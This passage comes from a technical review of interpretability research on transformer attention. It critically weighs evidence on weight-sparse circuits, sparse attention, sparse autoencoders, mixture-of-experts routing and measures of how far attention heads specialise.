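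The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. Their account of the bracket circuit leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons with another 1,217 connections. In harder tasks, concepts are often still spread across several parts of the network that also do other things, though much less so than in dense models.

The 16-fold figure also needs care, because counting edges favours sparse networks. A circuit of ten neurons with ten inputs each has 100 edges. Limiting each neuron to two inputs reduces that to 20, even though the circuit has just as many neurons and may do the task in the same way. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the comparison on three tasks in simple English, counting nodes (individual neurons and channels) instead of edges. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits on the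 two tasks that involved matching a pronoun to a name. On the third, recognising questions, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller. So the sparse models' advantage mostly remains when nodes are counted, but it depends on the task.

More seriously, Drori found that these small circuits may not be what the network uses. In one test, Drori changed the correct answer after a male name from "he" to "is", and after a female name from "she" to "when". No model would have learned this rule from its training text, but the pruning method still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got over 95% of the answers right. The circuit for the real task had about 10 nodes.

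Pruning can also remove the attention pattern that makes a head look specialised. In one full model, a head attended strongly from the last word to the person's name. The pruned circuit kept none of that head's queries or keys, so the head attended equally to every word. The head still worked because its remaining values were close to zero except at names. Anyone reading the circuit would have concluded that the head does not select anything.

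Drori then pruned one model 100 times on sentences about two people of opposite genders. A circuit could succeed either by matching the right person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the wrong person's. The full model got 89% of such sentences right, and 81% when both people had the same gender, where the second method fails, so it must have relied mainly on the first. Many of the 77 successful pruning runs found only the second. Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed and that the tests provide little evidence about sparse training itself.

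Gao and colleagues estimate that their weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. They have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect the method to reach frontier models. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao describes having to pretrain a new model as a drawback that the team accepts to get clean circuits.

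They also tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. They note that each bridge can be viewed as a sparse autoencoder whose dictionary is the sparse model's residual stream. The decomposition step therefore returns when the aim is to explain an existing model.

It is also hard to say how much of the heads' readability comes from sparse weights. Most of these models have heads only 16 numbers wide, and Gao and colleagues found anecdotally that narrow heads are less polysemantic. At the models' usual width of 2,048, heads this narrow would normally mean 128 per layer, compared with six in Kerce and Fox's models. With so many heads, fewer functions have to share one. A hard limit on activations, which typically keeps only the largest quarter at each point, is another possible cause.

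### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied when each individual weight matters, which avoided the problem of choosing a circuit. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short Python rule describing those places. A rule might be "the current word is *import* or *from*".

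They then test the rule. Let $\text{CE}_0$ be the normal loss and $\Delta\text{CE}$ the increase when the weight is off everywhere. $\text{CE}_f$ is the loss with the weight on only where the rule $f$ applies, and $\text{CE}_{\neg f}$ the loss with it on only where the rule does not apply. Then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_f - \text{CE}_0}{\Delta\text{CE}}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\neg f} - \text{CE}_0}{\Delta\text{CE}}$$

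and the score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Switching it back on where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.0001, so recovery is 0.9. Switching it on everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.0008, so inverse is 0.2. The score is 0.8, which passes their threshold of 0.75. A rule that applies to more than half of the text does not count, since it would succeed just by being broad.

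The pass rates depend heavily on how strict the test is. A pass in the last column requires a good and stable average over ten samples of new text.

| Model | Same text as the rule | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

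The two Drori models make the best comparison, because they share an architecture and a training set and differ in weight sparsity. On the strictest test the sparse one has about six times the rate of the dense one, which is good evidence that the cap makes weights more readable. (The abstract gives 12% to 31% for sparse models, which does not match any column.)

Still, about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model have no explanation that passes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's claim that the great majority of parameters have explanations is true only because they count the weights that are zero. However, their rules can describe only nearby words, so a weight that responds to meaning, or to something far back in the text, would fail even if it had a clear role. The rates also cover only feed-forward weights, so they don't measure how readable the attention heads are.

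In one of their examples, a neuron that appears to detect numbers has nine nonzero input weights, and the rules for these weights distinguish one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among other things. Whether the neuron has one job or several depends on how closely one looks, and the same will be true of attention heads.

### Sparse attention added after pretraining

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, leave the weights dense and reduce the number of places that heads read from. They start with a trained model, which avoids the cost of pretraining a new one. Softmax weights can be tiny but never exactly zero, so in an ordinary head a little information gets through from every earlier token. Draye and colleagues add a gate for each pair of positions, which is either open or closed:

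$$A_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big), \qquad \text{head} = \left[A \odot \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)\right]V$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the match between query and key into a probability that the gate is open. Further training then minimises the expected number of open gates in all layers while keeping the loss at or below a target $\tau$:

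$$\min_\theta \sum_\ell \mathbb{E}\,|A_\ell| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{CE} \le \tau$$

A multiplier automatically raises the penalty on open gates when the loss is below the target and lowers it when the loss is above. Each gate is either fully open or fully closed, but the architecture doesn't limit how many a head can open. Because the sparsity comes from the penalty, the results are evidence more about a training objective than about an architecture.

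GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention links, and its loss rose from 3.48 to 3.50. OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.24 to 2.29. Perplexity, which measures uncertainty about the next token, therefore rose by about 2% for GPT-2 and 5% for OLMo, which is small compared with the other methods here. The GPT-2 texts were only 64 tokens long, so the average head kept fewer than ten links in an entire text and attends to nothing at most positions.

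To measure readability, Draye and colleagues counted the heads and links needed to account for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer. When GPT-2 had to copy a letter from earlier in a sequence, the number of heads fell from 61 in the original model to 9 in the sparse one. On other tasks, such as working out who receives an object, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. The number of heads is the better evidence, because the number of links was almost bound to fall in models that have so few. However, Draye and colleagues compared the sparse models with the original ones, not with copies given the same extra training without the penalty, so the extra training could explain some of the difference.

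The researchers still used decomposition. For GPT-2, they fitted cross-layer transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce the output of feed-forward blocks. Transcoders produce features, and researchers can then trace how one feature influences another through the attention heads. In the sparse model, explaining 90% of a typical influence required 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer links between tokens. Analysing one prompt took several minutes instead of several hours.

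This reduces the work of tracing features, which is the kind of benefit advocates of readable architectures hope for, but it doesn't reduce the work of finding them. Both versions of GPT-2 used transcoders with the same relative dictionary size, and fitting transcoders to OLMo was not tried because it would have taken too much compute.

### A limit that disappears after training

*Self-Ablating Transformers* (Ferrao, Mikaelson and colleagues, 2025) applies a hard limit during training, using learned gates that let only the $k$ most relevant attention units and neurons stay active. The model makes each prediction both with and without the gates, and the training loss is the sum of the two losses. The researchers then remove the gates, which leaves a standard transformer. Any extra specialisation in its heads therefore comes from training, because the architecture does not enforce it.

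The tests of self-ablation used models with about three million parameters, trained on TinyStories. An automatic search for the circuit that identifies who receives something in a sentence found 79 edges in the baseline model and between 30 and 70 in the self-ablated models. Perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same average uncertainty, was 5.73 in the baseline and between 6.47 and 6.97 in the self-ablated models, which is 13% to 22% higher.

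A tighter limit did not reliably give a smaller circuit. When each layer set its own gates, the circuits had 36, 30, 54 and 36 edges for $k$ values of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Because the counts vary this much and no spread across seeds was reported, the best result of 30 is partly luck. All eight self-ablated models still had fewer edges than the baseline.

Ferrao and colleagues also fitted sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to both the self-ablated models and the baseline, a comparison missing from the dual-stream studies. On average, the SAEs used 7.22 dictionary entries at a time for the baseline and between 4.01 and 5.48 for the self-ablated models. Worse reconstruction does not explain the difference, because replacing the activations with the SAEs' reconstructions preserved slightly more of the self-ablated models' performance (scores of 0.65 to 0.72) than of the baseline's (0.63).

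**This is direct evidence that a change in training can make a model's activations simpler to decompose.** The evidence is limited because the SAEs were fitted after a feed-forward block in a single layer, not to the output of attention heads. The self-ablated models also predict text less well, and a weaker model may just have fewer features to find. Comparing them with a baseline of equal loss would help settle this.

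The "less sparsity" in the paper's subtitle refers to a rise in the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a set of numbers, from 0.44 to between 0.62 and 0.76. The paper describes this in some places as a norm of the activations and in others as a norm of the weights. Either way, it is a poor measure of sparsity, because doubling every number would double the norm without changing how many are zero. The result shows that the numbers got larger in total, but not that more of them are nonzero.

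Another option is to build the dictionary into the network permanently. Ferrao and colleagues describe codebook features, a 2023 design by Tamkin and colleagues, in which a layer after each component replaces its output with the few most similar entries from a large learned set. Many entries have recognisable functions, and changing them alters the model's behaviour in predictable ways. However, the design slows inference and does not fit existing tools. It still involves decomposition, but inside the model. One clear advantage over an SAE is that the network computes with the dictionary entries themselves, so they cannot be a bad approximation of what it computes with.

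### Separate parts that do the same work

Constraints that keep parts of a network apart depend on the assumption that those parts will take on separate jobs. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) tested this assumption in a toy setting and found that it does not hold in general.

Their networks consist of two small recurrent modules. Each module is densely connected internally, and a fraction $p$ of the possible connections between the two is present. The network receives two handwritten digits and must output the first if both are odd or both are even, and the second otherwise. Given 0 and 3, the answer is 3. The networks also learn the reverse rule, to keep the task balanced. An obvious way to divide the work is for each module to recognise one digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd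 or even.

Béna and Goodman measure how separate the modules are with a standard score, which for this network is

$$Q = \frac12 \cdot \frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

It runs from 0, when every possible connection is present, to 0.5, when the modules have no connections between them. To measure how different the modules' jobs are, they use three tests:

- **Probing.** They freeze the network and train a new classifier to name each digit from one module's output.
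- **Ablation.** They blank out a module and see how much worse the network recognises each digit.
- **Correlation.** They change one digit, keep the other the same, and see how much the module's activity changes.

Each test gives every pairing of module and digit a score, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A module's specialisation is the difference between its two scores. Suppose a classifier reading one module identifies the first digit correctly 95% of the time and the second 60% of the time. With chance at 10%, these become 0.944 and 0.556, so the module's specialisation is 0.39. If the other module has the same scores with the digits swapped, the network also scores 0.39 out of 1. Each module then contains more information about one digit, but still a lot about both.

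The 2021 version of the paper, which used earlier forms of the tests based on a bottleneck, a weight mask and a correlation, gives thresholds of 0.4 and 0.49 for $Q$ and reports little or no specialisation at 0.35. By the formula, a $Q$ of 0.35 corresponds to about 18% of the possible connections between the modules, 0.4 to 11%, and 0.49 to 1%. So two modules can be more than five times as densely connected internally as they are to each other and still show little or no specialisation.

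The published paper adds that specialisation appeared only when the parts of the input were meaningfully separable, was more likely when the network had few resources, and changed over time as information moved between the modules. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, a related theoretical study of linear networks, starts from the same premise that a modular design guarantees that the modules can be combined, but not that they specialise.

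In Béna and Goodman's networks, a fairly small number of remaining connections was enough for the modules to share their work. This is a concern for the dual-stream transformer, whose heads can still affect one another through queries and keys even in the strictest setting. Attention heads are not recurrent modules, though, so there is no reason to expect the same thresholds.

Mixture-of-experts models allow a similar check at a much larger scale. They replace each feed-forward block with many smaller blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few. The limit on active experts is strict, and developers often add a penalty that pushes the router to use all the experts equally. People often assume that experts specialise by subject, with some for mathematics and others for law. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, also includes shared experts that process every token, which should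 free the others to specialise.

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for this division in three models, OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, into nine domains and averaged the router's weights over the questions in each. For every layer, they listed each domain's top six or eight experts, depending on the model. To compare two domains, they divided the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one.

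The average was about 0.87 in all three models. Two lists of eight that have seven experts in common score 0.78, so most of the lists were nearly identical. Two random lists of eight from OLMoE's 64 experts would have only one in common on average. Wang and colleagues also identified a "standing committee" in each layer, the experts that rank consistently high in more than 80% of the domains. These committees typically had two to five members and received up to 70.5% of the routing weight. The 70.5% figure came from DeepSeek's model, despite its shared experts.

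Wang and colleagues then blocked the committee in single layers of DeepSeek's model. In the layers they highlight, correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%. This shows that the committee matters, but it doesn't show what the committee does. Removing most of a layer's routing weight would probably reduce accuracy whatever those experts did, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not systematically compare blocking the committee with blocking random experts.

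The overlap between domains is good evidence that experts do not divide up school subjects, but weaker evidence that they do not specialise at all. By default, Wang and colleagues recorded the routing only at the last token of each question. If the prompts all end with the same words, as multiple-choice prompts often do, the routing there would probably be similar even if the experts had divided up the earlier tokens.

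Their own examples suggest a different division of labour. In two of the models, words such as "what", "suppose" and "the" repeatedly go to the same committee members in several domains, while technical terms are scattered over many experts. Sorting the text by subject makes an expert that handles question words in every subject look like a generalist, even though it specialises in those words. Attention heads could easily be misjudged in the same way, so a researcher has to decide what would count as a separate job before measuring whether the heads specialise.

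## What feature decomposition finds inside heads, and when it is still needed

One way to decide what counts as a separate job is to use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find features in the heads' outputs. A head that writes several unrelated features then has several jobs. Researchers have done this for ordinary models. Their results show how specialised heads become without any constraint, and what decomposition a constrained architecture would have to make unnecessary.

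### Tracing features back to heads

The method comes from *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues. Each head $k$ computes a weighted average of value vectors, $u_k$, before the output matrix is applied. Kissane and colleagues join the averages from all $H$ heads in a layer into one vector, $u = [u_1, \dots, u_H]$, and train an SAE to reconstruct it. They use the averages because each head has its own slice of $u$, whereas the output matrix adds the heads together. They train one SAE per layer rather than one per head so that it can find features that several heads write jointly.

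Each dictionary entry $d_i$ is as long as $u$, so it also has one slice per head. The length of a slice indicates how much that head contributes to the feature, and head $k$'s share is

$$s_{ik} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_{m=1}^{H} \lVert d_{i,m}\rVert}$$

If a layer has two heads and an entry's slices have lengths of 0.8 and 0.6, the shares are 57% and 43%.

These shares depend only on the SAE's weights, so they are the same for every text. To find out which heads activated an entry on a particular text, the researchers use the encoder instead. Before the ReLU, and leaving out constant terms, the activation of entry $i$ is the dot product of $u$ with a row $w_i$ of the encoder, which splits by head:

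$$w_i \cdot u = \sum_{k=1}^{H} w_{i,k}\cdot u_k$$

Each $u_k$ is itself a sum over tokens, so the same trick shows which tokens the information came from. But it takes the attention weights as given, so it can't explain why the head attended to those tokens.

In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads, at most about 20 entries were active at a time. Replacing a layer's attention output with the SAE's reconstruction kept 76% to 99% of the benefit the model gets from that output. The researchers sampled only 30 entries per layer and could interpret 80% of them.

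### How many jobs GPT-2 small's heads do

Kissane and colleagues took the ten entries with the largest shares for each head. One of them then judged whether the ten were related, mainly from texts that activated the entries. Of the 144 heads, 14 (9.7%) plausibly did one job, because all ten entries were related. Eight more did one job with one or two exceptions, and four clearly did two jobs. The remaining 118 (81.9%) were polysemantic.

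The paper's headline estimate that about 90% of heads do at least two tasks counts every head except the 14 single-task ones, so it includes the eight with minor exceptions. Counting those eight as single-task would raise the number of single-task heads to 22, or 15%.

The researchers call their result a lower bound on polysemanticity because a head with ten related entries could still have another job, while a head with even one unrelated entry must have more than one. This assumes that the annotator judged correctly which entries were related. One head in layer 5 has ten top entries that all respond to the topic of the surrounding text. The annotator called it polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated, but the researchers acknowledge that it could equally be described as having a single job, tracking context. A broader definition of a job would also remove other heads from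 the 118.

They also ran an ablation test that doesn't depend on the SAE. The top entries for one head in layer 10 suggested two unrelated jobs, copying digits from earlier in the text and completing web addresses. The researchers wrote test texts for each job and ablated each head in the layer in turn. Removing this head did the most damage on both sets, which is good evidence that it has both jobs. They report this test for only one head, so the overall percentages depend on the annotator's judgement.

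The SAE also revealed a difference between two heads that had seemed to do the same job. Both are induction heads, which continue repeated text. If "Harry" was followed by "Potter" earlier, an induction head at the next "Harry" attends to "Potter". The top entries suggested that one of the two heads mostly needs a match of at least two repeated tokens. Attention patterns confirmed this, as the average weight this head put on the expected token rose from under 0.3 to over 0.7 when the match grew to two tokens or more. The other head was already at 0.7 with a single token.

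A constrained model would have to beat these figures, because if a tenth of its heads did only one job, it would be no more specialised than GPT-2 small by this measure. Since the threshold for "related" is so flexible, the annotator should also judge heads from the constrained model and its dense baseline without knowing which model each head comes from.

### Jobs spread over several heads

Counting the jobs each head does misses jobs that several heads share. Kissane and colleagues deliberately looked at entries that depend mostly on one head, and note that their method cannot detect a head's part in a shared job.

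A model might spread jobs across heads because it has more jobs than heads, just as it might store features in superposition because it has more features than dimensions. Suppose there are two heads and three jobs. Head 1 alone is active for job A, head 2 alone for job B, and both for job C. A later neuron that responds only when both heads are active can detect C. This works as long as jobs A and B never occur at the same position, because both heads would then be active, as they are for C. Both heads are polysemantic, and neither does job C alone.

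*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes a theoretical example in which three tasks share two heads. It leaves finding a real example to future work, but notes that many heads in language models often seem to do the same thing on some kinds of text. This is weak evidence of such sharing, since each head might be doing the whole task alone.

Better evidence comes from *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 update by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team. They ask readers to treat the results as preliminary. They trained multitoken transcoders, which learn features together with the way attention moves them between positions. Each feature can use a mixture of several heads' attention patterns. A version that allowed each feature only one head usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction error. Its features were also harder to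 interpret, because they more often linked seemingly unrelated tokens. A factor of two to four is large, even though one would expect the more flexible model to do somewhat better anyway.

They also report that features are spread across layers. An SAE trained jointly on the value vectors of two layers needed about half as many active entries as two separate SAEs with the same error. But the count could halve just because the value vectors in both layers contain the same information, such as the identity of the current word, which the joint SAE could represent with one entry instead of two. The result therefore doesn't show that the layers divide a job between them.

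If heads are the wrong unit, they could be replaced with better ones. Jermyn and colleagues first tried an attention replacement layer, which has many more heads than the original layer. It is trained to reproduce the original layer's output, with a penalty that keeps each new head simple. Some of the new heads performed recognisable functions, including induction, but the results were always messy. The researchers think poor training was the most likely reason and the approach could probably be made to work.

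*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* describes a version that did train, called Lorsa. For Pythia-160M, a small open model, it replaces the 12 heads in each layer with about 6,000, of which only 64 are active at each token. Each new head reads one direction from the residual stream and writes one direction back. One new head predicts "you" when the text repeats a phrase containing it, a job that was split almost equally between two of the original heads. About 25% of the new heads do jobs that were spread over several original heads. In 24 comparisons of how well a language model could explain them, Lorsa heads were easier to explain than SAE features in six and harder in three, with no significant difference in the other 15.

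The new heads are simple in what they copy, but what determines where they attend is about as complicated as before. When the Lorsa researchers made the queries and keys narrower than in the original heads, performance dropped significantly, so they kept the full width and had groups of 64 heads share the same queries and keys. Jermyn and colleagues regard this complexity as the biggest remaining problem. It also matters for the dual-stream transformer, which leaves queries and keys unrestricted.

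### One encoder per head, and explicit rules

A researcher can force each feature to belong to a single head instead of letting it spread across several. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does this for the image half of CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. Its transcoder has a separate encoder for each head, so each feature reads from only one head, and a shared decoder predicts the layer's attention output.

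Liu and colleagues compared the per-head dictionary with an ordinary shared dictionary of the same size. In the smaller of two models, the shared dictionary left between 6.8% and 9.4% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer, and the per-head version left between 8.8% and 12.0%. They report a penalty of 17% to 23% across both models, but they divide by the per-head version's larger error. Relative to the shared dictionary's error, the increase is roughly 21% to 29%, going by the ends of the reported ranges.

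In return, every entry belongs to a definite head. In the shared dictionary, the head that contributed most to an entry typically accounted for only 10% to 14% of it, not much more than the 6% to 8% expected by chance, so assigning such an entry to its top head is close to arbitrary. If entries in attention SAEs for language models were as mixed across heads, the counts for GPT-2 small would mean little. However, the ablation result suggests at least some of those entries reflect what a particular head does.

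A separate encoder for each head cannot show whether jobs are spread over several heads, because it confines each dictionary entry to one head. But the increase in error from this restriction, compared with a dictionary shared across heads, could be a useful measurement. **If a constraint gives heads separate jobs, this increase should be smaller in the constrained model than in its dense baseline.** Isolated heads that all duplicate the same information would not pass this test, because a shared dictionary could cover all the copies with one entry.

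Whichever dictionary a researcher uses, someone still has to work out what its entries mean, usually by reading the texts that activate them most. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, derive rules from the weights instead. They trained a separate SAE on each head of GPT-2 small and used existing SAEs to split the head's input into features. For an input feature $d_k$ at an earlier position, an input feature $d_q$ at the current one and an output feature $u$, they compute

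$$\text{attention score} = (d_q W_Q)\cdot(d_k W_K), \qquad \text{value score} = (d_k W_V)\cdot u$$

If both scores are high, an earlier $d_k$ followed by $d_q$ promotes the output feature. For example, one feature in the first layer activates at "then" when "If" came earlier. If the attention score is high and the value score is negative, the earlier feature suppresses the output. In the paper's illustration, a Canadian city followed by "speaks" promotes "English", but Montreal followed by "speaks" suppresses it. Such exceptions are easy to miss when reading the texts that activate a feature most strongly, because those texts will rarely include cases where it is suppressed. The exceptions seem to be common, although the paper variously puts the share of features affected at over a quarter, over a third and a majority.

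About 100 promoting rules describe most features well, though less well in later layers. The test was fairly easy, since the rules had to distinguish the texts that activated a feature most strongly from random texts that didn't activate it. A hundred rules is also a long description for one feature. The label "conditional sentences" for the same feature would be much more readable but predict less, so a comparison of readability has to account for length.

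### A test of need

For some questions, a dictionary adds little. Liu and colleagues wanted to find the heads that read text in images, because writing "Goose" on a picture of a cat can make CLIP label it a goose. They ranked heads with and without a dictionary, then checked the rankings by suppressing each head separately and measuring how much accuracy recovered. The best dictionary ranking had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the measured recovery in one model and 0.40 in another. A gradient-based ranking without a dictionary scored 0.65 and 0.40. The dictionary's main advantage was that it worked without images containing added text.

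A dictionary helped more in a case where researchers already knew what the heads did. When a sentence mentions John and Mary and then has John giving some milk to someone, the next word should be "Mary". Earlier work had identified the heads responsible and found that some of them send others a signal about position, but had not established what the signal was. Kissane and colleagues examined SAE entries which suggested that it records whether the repeated name came before or after "and". They tested this by replacing the relevant attention outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Outputs from sentences with different names and extra filler, but the same order around "and", preserved 93% of the model's preference for the right name, while outputs from sentences that changed only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%. Knowing each head's job had not been enough to explain the signal between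 them, and it might not be enough in a model with perfectly specialised heads either.

The claim about constrained architectures needs a test that covers many such questions. Suppose a judge, who may be a person or a language model, receives a description of a layer's attention that is at most $L$ words long. The judge then predicts how that attention will affect the model's output on new text. Let $R(L)$ be the share of correct predictions. The description can be about the model's own heads or about dictionary entries, and the difference is

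$$G = R_{\text{dict}}(L) - R_{\text{heads}}(L)$$

$G$ measures how much a dictionary adds for the same amount of reading. If the length of the descriptions weren't fixed, the dictionary would have an enormous advantage. The SAE for layer 5 of GPT-2 small has more than 44,000 entries, so one sentence per entry would take over 3,000 times as much text as one sentence for each of the 12 heads.

If the constraint reduces the need for decomposition, $G$ should be smaller in the constrained model than in its dense baseline. But a smaller $G$ can come about in two ways:

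$$G_{\text{dense}} - G_{\text{con}} = \underbrace{\left(R_{\text{heads}}^{\text{con}} - R_{\text{heads}}^{\text{dense}}\right)}_{\text{improvement in heads}} + \underbrace{\left(R_{\text{dict}}^{\text{dense}} - R_{\text{dict}}^{\text{con}}\right)}_{\text{decline in dictionary}}$$

The numbers in this table are invented to show the difference.

| Model | Dictionary | Heads | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
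| Dense baseline | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Constrained model A | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Constrained model B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

In model A, the heads became more readable, so people have less reason to fit a dictionary. In model B, the heads are as hard to read as before, and the dictionary got worse. That could happen if the constraint crowds more features into each head's slice, or if the researchers tuned the SAE's settings on the dense model. $G$ fell by 0.15 in both cases, but only model A supports the claim. Anyone reporting $G$ should therefore also report both scores and the usual controls for model size and loss.

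### An unreliable yardstick

All this assumes that a dictionary's readability score reflects how well it captures the model's features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) gives reason to doubt this. It compares fully trained SAEs with three partly random versions. The first has a decoder frozen at random values, and the second has a frozen encoder. The third, the soft-frozen version, lets each decoder direction move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at or above 0.8.

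Their summary figures put these baselines close to the trained SAEs on three tests:

- **Interpretability** (whether a language model can describe an entry well enough to predict which texts activate it): 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for the trained SAEs.
- **Probing** (whether the single best entry can detect a concept such as sentiment): 0.69 and 0.72.
- **Editing** (whether changing entries can make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating its language as French): 0.73 and 0.72.

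The results are a bit less damning than they look, because the soft-frozen version can still learn a lot. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. That is enough to take an entry from no alignment with a feature to a cosine of 0.6, whereas two random directions in the main model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The near-tie on editing depends on this version, since the frozen decoder scored only 0.57 to 0.62. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of entries scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Probing is the most worrying test, because at one setting the completely frozen decoder matched the trained SAE's score of 0.70.

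Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the best recovered 43%. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a judgement of SAEs themselves. For $G$, a difference of a few hundredths between two models' dictionary scores means very little, because a partly random dictionary can score that close to a trained one.

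The language model itself can also have random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) fitted SAEs to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies with random weights. It scored each entry by whether a language model could use the entry's description to recognise the tokens that activate it. The scores for trained and random weights overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in small models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

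The likely reason is that a random network still preserves which word is at each position, so an SAE can find entries that respond to single words, and those are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained models from random ones by measuring how widely an entry's activation is spread over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in trained models, while in random ones the entries stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

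This could distort a comparison between architectures. In the frozen variant of the dual-stream transformer, heads can copy only the original tokens, so a dictionary fitted to their outputs may contain many single-word entries. It would then get a high readability score because the heads copy simpler content, which says nothing about whether they have separate jobs. Reporting the spread over tokens next to the score would help to reveal this. (Scores for heads need their own comparison with chance.)

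The best reply to these criticisms is that some tests are much more discriminating than others. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) ran eight kinds of test on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Probing barely distinguished the designs, but all of them clearly beat the 0.65 scored by a classifier that used the model's raw activations. Korznikov and colleagues' frozen encoder also scored 0.65 at one setting, on the same model and layer, so probing does detect some of what SAEs learn.

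Two other tests separated the designs by 30% to 40%. One measures absorption, where an entry for a general concept has arbitrary gaps. For example, an entry for words starting with S might miss 5% of them because more specific entries represent those words instead. The other test starts with a classifier that has learned to use gender as a clue to profession, and checks whether removing a few entries stops the classifier from doing so. Korznikov and colleagues' main tests of their random baselines did not include either of these, so trained SAEs might beat the baselines by more on them.

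$G$ also has no single value, because different tests give different results. Karvonen and colleagues found that larger dictionaries generally improved interpretability scores but, in most designs, made absorption worse. They argue against combining the tests into one number, because any weighting would be arbitrary. A constrained model could have a smaller $G$ by one test and a larger $G$ by another, and a researcher who chose the test after seeing the results could report whichever looked better.

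The dual-stream models, which have fewer than 30 million parameters, may also be too small for some SAE tests. On the test involving gender and profession, the best SAE design had an advantage in a model with two billion parameters but not in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that small models represent such concepts too weakly for the test to work. If so, the most discriminating tests are the least usable on the dual-stream models, which need them most. For models this small, it seems safer to score descriptions of the heads by whether a judge can use them to predict the results of experiments that don't involve a dictionary, such as swapping "and" for "alongside". If the descriptions alone are enough to predict those results, nobody needs a dictionary for the question being tested.

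## Measuring specialisation from attention patterns

Attention weights are easy to save, so attention patterns are the usual evidence that heads have specialised. Scoring specialisation from these patterns is harder, because a score can rise for reasons unrelated to heads performing different functions. Much of the evidence for the dual-stream transformer consists of such scores.

### How little the patterns overlap

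Kerce and Fox measure specialisation by how different the heads' attention patterns are. They average each head's attention over a set of texts, write the result as one long list of numbers $\mathbf{a}_h$, and compare every pair of the $H$ heads:

$$\text{index} = 1-\frac{2}{H(H-1)}\sum_{\text{pairs } i,j}\cos(\mathbf{a}_i,\mathbf{a}_j)$$

Here $\cos$ is the cosine similarity of two patterns, which is their dot product divided by the product of their norms. The index is one minus the average similarity over all $H(H-1)/2$ pairs of heads. It is 0 when all heads have the same pattern and 1 when no two heads attend to the same place.

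Suppose two heads look back over four tokens, one with weights (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and the other with (0.3, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2). The dot product is 0.28 and each list has a squared length of 0.30, so the cosine is 0.93 and the index is 0.07. The table shows what happens if we double or quadruple the attention scores (the logits, before the softmax). The last column gives each head's entropy, which measures how spread out its attention is.

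| Scores multiplied by | First head | Second head | Index | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.07 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 0.53, 0.30, 0.13, 0.03 | 0.30, 0.53, 0.03, 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.72, 0.23, 0.05, 0.00 | 0.23, 0.72, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.73 |

The index rises about sixfold, although each head's ordering of the four tokens by attention weight is unchanged. If the heads had all given the most weight to the same token, enough sharpening would have pushed the index towards 0 instead.

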